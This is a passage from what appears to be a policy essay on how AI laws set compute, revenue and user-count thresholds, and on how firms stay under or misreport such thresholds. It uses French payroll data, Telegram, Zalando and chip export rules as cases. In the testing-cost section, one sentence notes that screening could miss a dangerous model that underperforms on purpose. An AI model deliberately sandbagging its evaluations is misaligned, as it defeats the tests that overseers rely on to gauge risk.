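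The early evidence fits the lower part of the first range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became one of the first. That is about 13 a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 21 a year, and reaching 306 would take nearly 80. This is a rough check because Epoch AI has to estimate the training compute that developers often keep secret.

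Kumar and Manning chose the higher figure, 10^26, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, used it to decide which models needed controls. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, within weeks of the forecast. California adopted the same threshold that September, and New York followed, so the forecast is now more useful as a guide to the reach of state law.

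A relative threshold would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028. The drawback is that the threshold rises whenever someone trains a bigger model. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises tenfold, and models between the old and new thresholds are no longer covered, though they are just as capable of helping someone build a weapon. A relative rule therefore suits a regulator that wants to limit its workload better than one concerned about a fixed level of danger.

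Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. TheAI models were measured on how well they predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous skills may not have fallen at quite the same pace.

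DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model scored higher than Llama on most of the standard tests the company ran. The EU presumes that Llama poses systemic risk but does not presume this of DeepSeek-V3. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V3 under Annex XIII, but someone would first have to identify the model and argue for designating it.

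**These laws don't count the computing power a model uses to answer.** A model can reach better answers by reasoning at length, as o1-mini did, or by trying a problem many times and picking the best attempt. It performs roughly two operations per parameter in use for each token it writes. DeepSeek-V3 therefore uses about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it reasons for 100,000 tokens first. The extra reasoning may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the model's size under these laws.

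If customers generated a trillion tokens a day with this model, within about 45 days its use would consume more computing power than its training did. The compute thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's presumption count only operations spent on training.

The FRONTIER Act's total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Training a model to reason therefore adds to the total, but the reasoning it does after release isn't counted.

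Counting the computing power used to run a model toward the threshold would be awkward, because the developer doesn't know the figure in advance and a customer can raise it at will. It would also treat very different uses alike, since a trillion tokens a day might come from a hundred million people asking for recipes or from a few thousand copies of a model looking for software flaws. It would be more practical to test each model with as much computing power as a determined user could afford, and to repeat the tests when that amount grows. But this applies only to models already covered, so it does nothing about a small model under the threshold.

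### Who can change the number

Regulators can deal with some of this if they have the power to update the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and would require a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware.

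Those instructions conflict. Raising the threshold would exclude the growing number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that no longer worry anyone. But better algorithms mean that a dangerous model can be trained with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold or stop relying on it. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations gave serious help with a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer into the scheme without a new Act of Congress.

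It is understandable that legislators would want a threshold that can only rise, since it gives small developers some certainty and companies dislike rules that can expand without a vote. But certainty for small developers is a weak reason to leave a known dangerous model uncovered. A power to lower the threshold after a public finding about a specific capability would disturb few of them.

### Regulating the company

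In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to these problems by proposing that duties depend on the company that develops frontier AI, rather than on each model's properties or how people use it. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research is probably near the frontier, whether it trains one enormous model, ten small ones or something unlike today's models. Its spending remains a sign of this even when a new technique moves computing power from training to use.

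A rule about the company could also require it to manage the risks of everything it develops. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer trains a compact model from scratch with 10^25 operations, the framework need not cover it, even if the model is nearly as good as the company's flagship at finding software flaws. The company may also give the compact model to far more people.

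Some important safeguards, such as server locks, staff checks and rules about who may run an unreleased model, protect all of a company's models. An insider who can copy one model's weights can probably copy several. It therefore makes little sense for a company's need for good security to depend on whether each model took 0.9 × 10^26 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train.

Bank supervision already works this way: the Federal Reserve watches the largest banks as institutions and does not begin again with every loan.

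A spending threshold could miss laboratories that develop models cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so the company's real spending was much higher, but it could still have been well under $1 billion a year.

A defender of these laws can reply that big spenders usually reach a new capability first. The public then learns about the danger from a company that has a framework, an auditor and a reporting duty, and legislators have some time to prepare for the followers. I am inclined to agree that big spenders get there first, but also to think that legislators may have too little time. If the necessary compute really halves every eight months, the followers' costs fall by nearly two-thirds in a year, and a legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a bill.

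Spending is also hard for outsiders to check. A private company need not publish its research budget, and a conglomerate has to decide how much of a data centre's cost to assign to AI development. Training compute is hard to check too, but researchers can estimate it from a model's size and training data when the developer publishes them.

Duties on a company can also be vaguer than duties on a model. An inspector can establish fairly clearly whether a developer ran a particular test on a model before release, but has to judge whether the company as a whole manages risk well, and a confident company with good lawyers may win a dispute over that judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore depends on a few very capable supervisors, which is one reason it concentrates on a few very large firms.

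The FRONTIER Act's tiers combine both approaches, using training compute to determine which developers are covered and company finances to determine the extent of their duties. Because every tier begins at 10^26 operations, a developer that spends $3 billion a year on highly capable models trained with just under that much compute has no duties under the bill.

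## How firms stay under a threshold or dispute the count

A developer that keeps its models just under 10^26 operations may have good technical reasons, or may want to avoid the duties that start there. The training figures alone would not tell a regulator which. Thresholds can fail in four ways, and they call for different remedies. Suppose a law adds duties at 1 million users:

| What happens | Invented example | Deliberate response to the threshold? |
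|---|---|---|
| Staying small | A provider closes sign-ups at 990,000 users | Yes |
| Splitting or relabelling | A provider divides its app between two companies with 700,000 users each, or calls its chatbot a game character | Yes |
| Reporting a low count | A provider has 1.2 million users and declares 950,000 | Yes |
| Outgrowing an exemption unnoticed | An exempt provider reaches 5 million users and nobody checks | No |

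Compounding pharmacies added a vitamin to GLP-1 drugs so that the product would be classed as something other than a copy. The New England Compounding Center grew too large for its exemption while officials debated its "role" and nobody counted its doses.

A company can lawfully stay under a threshold by remaining small, and often by splitting its operations. It can also lawfully report a low count based on a reasonable reading of the definition, but not one it knows is false. The regulator may be unable to distinguish these cases because it sees only a number slightly below the threshold.

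### How a spike reveals avoidance

With data on enough firms, economists can detect avoidance without knowing any firm's motives. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases. In France, the number of firms with n employees is roughly proportional to n^−1.8, so for every 100 firms with 49 employees there should be about 96 with 50.

If firms want to avoid a rule that starts at 50 employees, some that would have had 50 or 55 will stop at 49. This produces a spike in the number of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, which economists call *bunching*. A rule with no effect on firm size would leave the distribution of sizes unchanged.

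Bunching just below a threshold is good evidence that firms are reacting to it, but it doesn't show whether they changed their size or only the number they reported. The best-known study of bunching has this problem.

### France's 50-employee rules

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council with its own budget, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with staff. Collective dismissals also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the size distribution of firms to estimate the cost of these rules.

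The data came from the tax returns of about 2.2 million firms a year between 1995 and 2007. The main estimates use data on manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms was unusually high from about 46 employees, dropped sharply at 50 and recovered at about 59. Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. About 12% stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

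Beyond the gap, the numbers fell smoothly again but stayed lower than the pattern among small firms would predict. The estimate depends mostly on this shortfall. The steps are:

1. Assume that better managers run larger firms, and that each extra worker adds somewhat less output than the last.
2. Suppose the rules add 2.3% to the cost of each worker in firms with 50 or more. At the same wage, the model then has those firms employ about 11% fewer people than they otherwise would.
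3. If every large firm is 11% smaller, there will be about 9% fewer firms at any given size above the gap.
4. Working backwards, a shortfall of about 9% implies a cost of 2.3% per worker.

The spike and the gap then show how much of the cost is fixed, meaning that it arrives all at once. Surprisingly, the fixed part came out negative, at −0.94 of one worker's annual wage. The total cost for a firm with 50 workers is therefore 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of a worker's annual wage, which is roughly €6,700 a year, or 0.4% of the payroll. At 100 workers it is about €43,000. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the records firms must keep may also help them run their business, which would offset some of the cost.

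The paper's estimates range from 0.7% to 5.9% per worker, depending on how quickly extra workers are assumed to become less productive.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, assuming that wages adjust only partly and the rules therefore cause unemployment. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, almost all of it from the cost of complying. Only 0.02% of GDP would be lost because firms are the wrong size. In this model, workers and large firms lose, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and have none of the extra duties.

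Those figures estimate only what the duties cost. They leave out wider benefits, such as public healthcare savings if health and safety committees prevent accidents, so they cannot show whether the duties are worth having. An estimate based on AI developers bunching below a safety threshold would have the same limitation.

### Smaller firms or smaller numbers?

French employers report their own headcount on their tax returns. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared that figure with social security records, which list every employee's start date, end date and hours. Those records would be hard for an employer to manipulate, because payroll software generates them and they determine employees' pensions.

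The spike at 49 disappeared when they recalculated each firm's headcount from these records using the tax return's definition, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter.

Honest mistakes are common in these returns. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared the same size as the records showed, according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the research. But honest mistakes should not depend on where the threshold is, and the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% right at 50. Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. This pattern is hard to explain without deliberate under-reporting.

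The headcount that legally triggers a works council is measured in full-time equivalents, calculated month by month, with special treatment for temporary staff and apprentices. Outsiders can't do that calculation. A union looking for firms without a works council can look up only the headcount declared on the tax return, which is a different number. Tax inspectors have little reason to check the declared figure because it doesn't affect the tax bill.

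The duty therefore depended on the size a firm declared. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% once the declared size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues considered false reporting but doubted that it mattered much, because penalties were heavy, France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and people who come to work every day are hard to hide. They also found that productivity and investment per worker rose just below the threshold, which suggests that good firms were holding back on hiring. But under-reporting could produce the same pattern. If a firm with 52 employees declares 49, its investment per worker looks 6% higher than it is.

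The two teams also disagree about the payroll records. Garicano and colleagues still saw a break at 50 in one version, though it was less clear. Their cost estimates were similar because those depend mainly on the shortfall among larger firms. Askenazy and colleagues saw no break. They also followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on growth.

The payroll evidence seems convincing, and most of the spike probably existed only on paper. The evidence is less decisive about the overall cost, since some firms may really have stayed small. But a cost estimate that assumes every firm above 50 employees obeyed the law is likely to be too high if many did not.

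A cost of 0.4% of payroll gives a firm little reason to turn away customers or staff, but it may be reason enough to falsely report 49 employees if nobody checks. If AI providers cluster below a threshold, a legislature might conclude that the duties are limiting growth and relax them, when the problem is that nobody verifies the count.

### Telegram's number

Whether a company meets the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also depends on the numbers it reports. Telegram, a messaging app, reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024. By May the European Commission was in touch with the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024).

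Telegram argued that the relevant number was even lower because only some of its functions count as an "online platform". Kroet (2024), in *Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA*, reports that the regulator in Belgium, where Telegram has its EU legal representative, accepted that the total depends on the counting method. The regulator added that it had received no figure above 45 million.

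The Commission also had its science service, the Joint Research Centre, run a technical investigation to establish Telegram's true number of users, according to Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*. Space War reported that the Commission would designate Telegram if the figure was at least 45 million. Telegram insisted that it followed EU law.

Two years later, Telegram was still outside the top tier. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026), in *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, note that it has published no exact EU figure since the 41 million, though it has more than 1 billion users worldwide. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* gives only "significantly fewer than 45 million" as of February 2026.

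There are fair reasons to suspect that Telegram exceeds the threshold of 45 million EU users, but they fall well short of proof. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón mention independent research suggesting that the real figure is above 45 million. They also point out that anyone can read Telegram's public channels without subscribing, and that the Commission's guidance counts everyone exposed to a platform's content. But much of Telegram is private messaging, which the Commission left out when it counted WhatsApp's users. Telegram could therefore have far more than 45 million EU users in total and still be below the threshold.

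A figure near the threshold is little evidence by itself that a firm manipulated its count. ChatGPT's search feature once reported a figure as close to the threshold as Telegram's, but its next figure was far above it. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that Roblox declared 46.6 million users, even though a count only 4% lower would have kept it out of the top tier. A French-style test cannot help either, because it needs thousands of firms and the DSA's top tier has only a few dozen services.

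Outsiders can't examine Telegram's method either. CADA's *Avis n° 2026-110* (2026), an opinion from Belgium's commission on access to official documents, recounts how a journalist at the news organisation Follow the Money asked the Belgian regulator for its correspondence about the count. The regulator released redacted versions of its own exchanges with Telegram but withheld the European Commission's, which the Commission had classed as sensitive. The public therefore can't tell whether the estimate came out below 45 million or was too uncertain to use.

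### Zalando's visitors

Zalando, a German online clothes shop, disputed its user count. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site, but only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* summarises Zalando's argument that people who bought only from Zalando itself should not count.

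The Commission counted everyone who visited the site, which came to more than 83 million monthly users, nearly twice the threshold. Zalando claimed about 30 million, a third below the threshold, based on the value of other companies' sales on the site.

The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission against Zalando in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) explains that the legal test is whether people were exposed to information from the outside sellers. Where Zalando and an outside company sold the same item, shoppers saw a single product page and learned who was selling it only after choosing a size. Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all.

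Sales were a poor measure of exposure, since most people look at more things than they buy. Under the ruling, a company that can't measure the relevant users has to accept the larger number. That gives it a good reason to keep better records, but it might also encourage the company to redesign its site so that fewer visits count.

If the reasoning in the Zalando case applied to chatbots, the Commission could count every ChatGPT user if OpenAI could not identify those who triggered a search. This extrapolates from a case about a clothing retailer, and Zalando said it would appeal.

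Zalando also told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law". This complaint seems justified. The DSA lets the Commission adopt a binding method for counting users, but Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón found that the Commission still relied on non-binding guidance in July 2026. A binding method might have shortened the dispute, though Zalando would still have faced a count based on exposure. It would also make Telegram's figure easier to check.

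### Chips that met the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restriction applied only to chips that reached both a numerical limit on calculation speed and another on how fast they could exchange data with other chips.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. These chips could still calculate quickly but were legal to export because they fell below one of the two limits.

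The company complied with the law by designing a chip to meet the government's published limit, much as a carmaker designs an engine to meet an emissions limit. If a chip could meet the limit and still be more useful for training AI than officials wanted, they had chosen the wrong measure.

In October 2023, the government removed connection speed from the test and relied on computing performance, including performance relative to the size of the chip. Firms could no longer keep a fast chip below the limits by slowing its connections.

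Much of the first version's weakness came from joining two limits with "and." When a rule applies only to products that exceed both limits, a company can avoid it by reducing whichever quantity its customers will miss least. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same structure, because its spending test puts a developer in the higher tiers only if the developer also has enough revenue.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the export controls also depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. Even a well-chosen limit on the product would not by itself let officials verify who uses it.

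### Evidence from AI safety laws

There is no well-documented case yet of a developer shrinking a training run, or misstating its size, to escape an AI safety law. Most discussion of this is prediction. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect laws that count training compute to lead developers to do it. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) sensibly recommend that legislators consider how well a definition resists circumvention.

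The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the laws are new, few developers are near the thresholds, and many keep their training compute secret. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. False figures could therefore go unnoticed, as they did on French tax returns.

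A model slightly below a threshold would not be proof that its developer deliberately avoided the threshold. The developer might have run out of money or data, or found a more efficient way to train the model.

The incentive to stay under a threshold probably varies a lot with the duty it triggers. Developers compete on capability, so few would accept a noticeably weaker model to avoid publishing a safety framework. A licence that delays a product by months would be a much stronger reason, so firms would probably try harder to stay under the MONITOR Act's threshold than SB 53's. A developer gives up less by understating a figure than by training a weaker model, so false reporting may be the more likely problem where the duty is light.

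Reporters have documented technology companies lobbying over definitions before laws pass, for example to keep certain products out of state chatbot rules. This is legal, but it can take more products out of a law than careful counting can afterwards.

### What the legal replies cost

A law can discourage splitting by counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does with revenue. In the French data, splitting appears to be a real but limited problem. Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 employees among independent firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting can't explain all of it. The break became less pronounced when they counted each group's subsidiaries together, so some groups may have split themselves up.

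A rule that counts affiliates together has to define an affiliate. If a 20% shareholding is enough, a startup could inherit heavy duties from an investor that doesn't control it. User counts are also harder to combine than revenue. A group with three apps of 20 million users each might reach 60 million different people or barely more than 20 million, and finding out may require it to track people across all three.

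Averaging over time understates rapid growth and makes the count harder to check. France required a works council only after a firm had reached 50 employees in at least 12 of the previous 36 months, and then gave it another year to comply. A seasonal business that passed 50 for three months every summer would have reached only nine months out of 36 and never needed a council. An employee checking whether the firm was over the threshold would have needed three years of payroll records.

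Covering developers that meet any one of several thresholds closes the gap that the chip rule left. A developer that keeps its revenue low would still be covered if its spending or test results were high enough. Arnold and colleagues favour compute thresholds as a first filter, combined with other definitions, tiers and exemptions, and consider capability tests an especially promising addition. But each added measure brings in some firms that pose little risk, like the supermarket chain with a small chatbot trial, and every company near any of the thresholds has to keep another set of figures. Exemptions can remove some of the low-risk firms, but each exemption can also be disputed.

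A law can also let officials designate a firm that is below the threshold, as the AI Act lets the European Commission do with models. This is the best way to deal with a company that is clearly dangerous but deliberately stays small enough to avoid the rules. The Commission has less discretion over Telegram, because it may replace the company's user count with its own but must still find 45 million users. Wider discretion leaves firms unsure which duties they will have, and officials need evidence that can survive a court challenge. Officials may also hesitate to use the power against a politically sensitive company.

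Audited figures would have helped most with the French problem, where another government database already held a better count. Supporters of a 2019 law that softened France's thresholds cited Garicano and colleagues' estimate. Askenazy and colleagues reply that legislators should first have made sure firms obeyed the existing rules.

For AI, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, although they don't cover a developer's own data centres or add up its use across several cloud companies. Counters built into the chips could fill those gaps, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

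An audit is useful only if it also covers firms below the threshold, so it imposes costs on the companies the threshold was meant to spare. A law could limit those costs by requiring audited figures only from firms above, say, half the threshold, and exact but unaudited figures from the rest. Requiring exact figures every six months would also make it much harder for a firm to outgrow its exemption unnoticed. "Significantly fewer than 45 million" could mean 20 million or 40 million, so a regulator can't see a trend in it.

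The last option is to make duties grow gradually. Suppose a provider earns $5 a year from each user, and passing 1 million users brings a flat cost of $1 million. It would need 1.2 million users to earn as much as it did at the threshold, so a provider that expects to reach only 1.1 million is better off stopping at the threshold. If the duty instead cost $1 for each user above 1 million, every new user would still add $4, so the provider would have no reason to stop. It would also gain less by lying about the count, since leaving out 10,000 users could save $1 million under the flat charge but only $10,000 under the gradual one.

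A regulator could make some duties grow with use, for example by requiring a larger sample of conversations for review or more frequent audits. Other duties can't be scaled this way. A provider either has a procedure for suicidal users or lacks one, and running half of a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons may be of little use.

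## Which duties should bind everyone and which should depend on scale

A legislature can choose a separate trigger for each duty, based on how the harm it is meant to prevent grows and whether the cost of compliance is fixed. Cheap duties that prevent severe harm to individual users should apply to everyone. Expensive duties against harms that appear only with wide use can start at a user threshold. Duties against theft or weapons misuse should depend on what the model can do.

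| Duty | How the harm grows | Cost | Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | In any way | Fixed, tiny | Offering a covered kind of system, or starting a very large training run | A regulator can't notice growth at a company it has never heard of |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Levels off early, or needs no users | Fixed per model: low for screening, high for full tests | Screening for every developer of a general-purpose model; full tests if screening suggests danger | One competent attacker may be enough |
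| Securing model weights | Independent of use | Mostly fixed, high | Capability, with training compute as an early sign | A thief can misuse a model that has no customers |
| Incident reporting | In proportion to use, plus accidents inside the company | Small fixed cost, then a cost per incident | Everyone in the scheme | A company with few incidents has little to report |
| Protection of minors | In proportion to young users | Low for basic safeguards; per user for age checks | Type of product | The harm to one child can be severe enough to justify cheap safeguards at almost any size |
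| Independent audit | Depends on what the auditor checks | Fixed, high, recurring | Users for consumer safeguards; capability or spending for frontier safety | A small provider pays nearly the same fee to protect far fewer people |
| Society-wide risk assessment | Appears only with wide use | Fixed, high | Users of the model across all products | A slight bias in a chatbot with 5,000 users can't shift a national debate |
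| Researcher access | Helps to uncover every kind of harm | Almost nothing for permission to test; high for access to data | Permission from everyone; data above a user threshold | Permission needs only a change to the terms of service |

### How the triggers would work

Registration could be a short form giving the company's name, a contact, the model it uses and a rough range for its number of users. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) think it would be unreasonable to make every provider report exact user counts. They would require monthly figures only from providers with many users, regardless of staff or revenue, because a small company can serve a lot of people. A rough range is much easier to report than a monthly count, so a law could require the range from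 everyone and the count only from providers with many users.

Röttger and colleagues would also require a provider to keep reporting until it shows that it has fallen below the threshold. This would settle when the duties end, which California's SB 942 leaves unclear.

The fixed cost of testing can depend on how dangerous the model looks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, start from the EU principle that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. For a test, this means that it must be informative about the risk, that no less burdensome test would be equally informative, and that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying.

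Their example is a model that might help someone find and exploit unknown software flaws. One test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, though a pass proves little. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most to run.

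Suppose screening a model costs $5,000, full testing costs $500,000, and 5 models out of 100 look dangerous enough to need full testing. Screening all 100 and fully testing 5 would cost $3 million, compared with $50 million for fully testing all of them. The saving is worthwhile only if screening rarely misses a dangerous model. It could miss one if testers prompt the model badly or the model underperforms on purpose.

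Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity. Limited capacity is a good reason to let a small developer use the cheaper of two equally informative tests, but not to let it use a weaker test on a model that has already shown signs of danger.

A developer needs to protect a model's weights before it has finished testing the model, so the first security duties can depend on training compute instead of test results. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen for capable models, but not as a way to govern those models after training. A developer could therefore owe basic security from the start of a large training run, and stronger security if tests later show serious risks.

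Incident reporting can bind everyone if the form is short and the list of incidents is narrow. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a tightly defined set of harms and requesting more documentation for more serious incidents. They would make reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They also warn that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as some evidence on how vaccine reactions are reported suggests. User reports therefore matter most at small providers, where nobody else is likely to be watching for incidents.

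Society-wide assessment is the clearest case for a user threshold. Röttger and colleagues describe risks that exist only because many people use the same model, such as a political slant, a habit of reinforcing stereotypes or a repeated error about climate change. The model doesn't have to be especially capable. They believe these risks are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are "almost certainly materialising right now". The size of their effects is less settled. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved opinion, although a biased model could influence people for years and on many subjects.

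For this duty, the regulator should count users by model rather than by app, because 200 apps that share one model also share its biases. Röttger and colleagues propose that every provider above the reporting threshold report how many people use each model through the provider's apps and programming interface. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to matter little.

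Their study also shows why a single trigger should not impose every duty. The EU's AI Act gives a model "systemic risk" status for its capability, its reach or both, and imposes the same duties in each case. Röttger and colleagues note that protecting a model's weights and trying to make it misbehave mainly address dangerous capabilities. The developer of a weak but popular model could therefore have to provide expensive protection against theft, when checking the model for bias would be more useful.

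Researcher access involves two separate duties, to allow good-faith safety testing and to share users' conversations with researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, so people who test a model without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish good-faith testing. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea. This promise costs a small provider almost nothing if it can limit automated tests that would overload its servers. Sharing users' conversations costs much more, because someone has to vet the researchers and protect the data. It may also be riskier for privacy on a small service, where a few details could identify a user.

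### Four providers under three regimes

A fully uniform law would apply all eight duties to everyone. A fully scaled law would apply all eight at 1 million monthly users or more, and none below that. A mixed law would follow the table above, with minimum duties for everyone and added tiers based on users or capability.

Suppose the full set of duties costs any provider $2 million a year and the floor costs $30,000. These figures are invented and exclude costs that rise with the number of users.

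| Provider | Fully uniform | Fully scaled by users | Floor with added tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with 100 million users | Covered, at 2 cents per user | Covered | Covered by the floor and the user tiers |
| Companion app with 60,000 mostly teenage users | Covered, at $33 per user | Missed | Must protect minors and report incidents, at 50 cents per user |
| Laboratory with a powerful model and no public users | Covered, but also owes duties designed for public services | Missed | Must test and secure the model and report internal accidents |
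| Group releasing open weights | Covered, but can't secure weights that it publishes | Missed, because it has no accounts to count | Must screen the model before release; hosting companies report its use |

The three versions of the law treat the large chatbot almost the same way. The fully scaled version does not cover the other three providers, although one serves teenagers and the other two may have dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 50,000 would cover the companion app, but still not the laboratory or, in most cases, the open-weights group.

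Some of the uniform version's faults are easy to fix. A uniform rule can specify which kind of product each duty covers, so that a laboratory without customers doesn't have to check customers' ages. The companion app is a harder case. If it earns $10 per user, its annual revenue is $600,000, less than a third of what the full set of duties costs.

Whether the app should get relief from the remaining duties depends on how much harm the floor prevents. At the earlier invented figure of $100 per user a year for severe harm, the app's users face $6 million of expected harm. If the floor halves that, it prevents $3 million of harm for $30,000. The remaining duties cost another $1.97 million, so they are worth imposing only if they prevent at least about two-thirds of the remaining harm. Outside audits and society-wide assessments probably wouldn't do that for an app of this size. But if they would,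 they should be required, even if the app had to close as a result.

The mixed version also leaves a gap, because nobody independently checks the companion app's safeguards. Its operator could register, describe a good procedure for suicidal users and never build it. If severe harm strikes one user in 100,000 each year, an app with 60,000 monthly users would run for about 20 months on average before the first case, which is a long time to wait for evidence. The law could narrow this gap by letting the regulator order an audit after a credible complaint, regardless of how many users the app has. China's rules would already require the operator to assess the app's safety at launch, but the app has too few monthly users to trigger the later assessment.

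The laboratory's case shows why the capability tier has to cover internal deployment. *Beyond Training* notes that the EU AI Act's exceptions for internal use make compute thresholds even harder to rely on. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would stay in the lowest tier as long as it had no revenue.

The hardest unresolved question is how to treat open-weight models. Screening can show a group that its model may be dangerous, but a duty to secure a dangerous model would in effect forbid publishing it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would generally exempt open models and allow a restriction only if officials show that open release materially increases a specific risk, that lighter measures are inadequate and that the restriction is narrow. This exemption would protect a lot of useful work, but it should not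 cover screening, because nobody can recall published weights.

Once a model's weights are public, Bommasani and colleagues would ask the companies that host it for usage figures. Röttger and colleagues would count those hosts' users and ignore downloads. Neither approach would detect someone running a private copy.

### Duties for companies that modify a model

The companion app's maker probably rents or downloads a model and then trains it to be affectionate. The original developer's tests don't cover that change, but repeating every test would cost far more than the app earns.

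The EU's AI Office suggested that a company that modifies a model should take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses at least a third as much computing power as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $18 million of rented computing at the rates assumed earlier, so almost no companion app would reach it.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that duties should grow with the extent of the modification and the likelihood and severity of the harm, because even a little extra training can make a model behave much worse. They would keep the one-third test but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of who the change might harm and how. Either test could make the modifier responsible.

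A company that connects a model to its ordinary archives would normally pass the scan, but one that connects it to a nuclear regulator's documents might not. Hacker and Holweg also discuss a chatbot that gave suicidal advice after its trainers overlooked psychological warning signs. They would normally treat that training as a substantial modification, which is the result the companion app's users need.

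One proposal would require a company that substantially modifies a model to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. After a minor modification, the company would only have to analyse the consequences internally and document them. To find out who caused a fault, testers would compare the original and modified models on the same tests. If only the modified model gives dangerous advice, the modification is probably the cause.

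Small firms that mainly customise existing models could use templates, codes of conduct and the consequence scan, but would remain just as liable for injuries. This seems a good way to reduce a fixed cost without excusing harm, though it relies on each firm to judge its own work. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect firms to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid being classed as providers. A law that adopted their test would need officials who could reject an implausible scan.

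### What experts and companies have said

The best evidence on expert opinion is a survey by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners. They invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside the network. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

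| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
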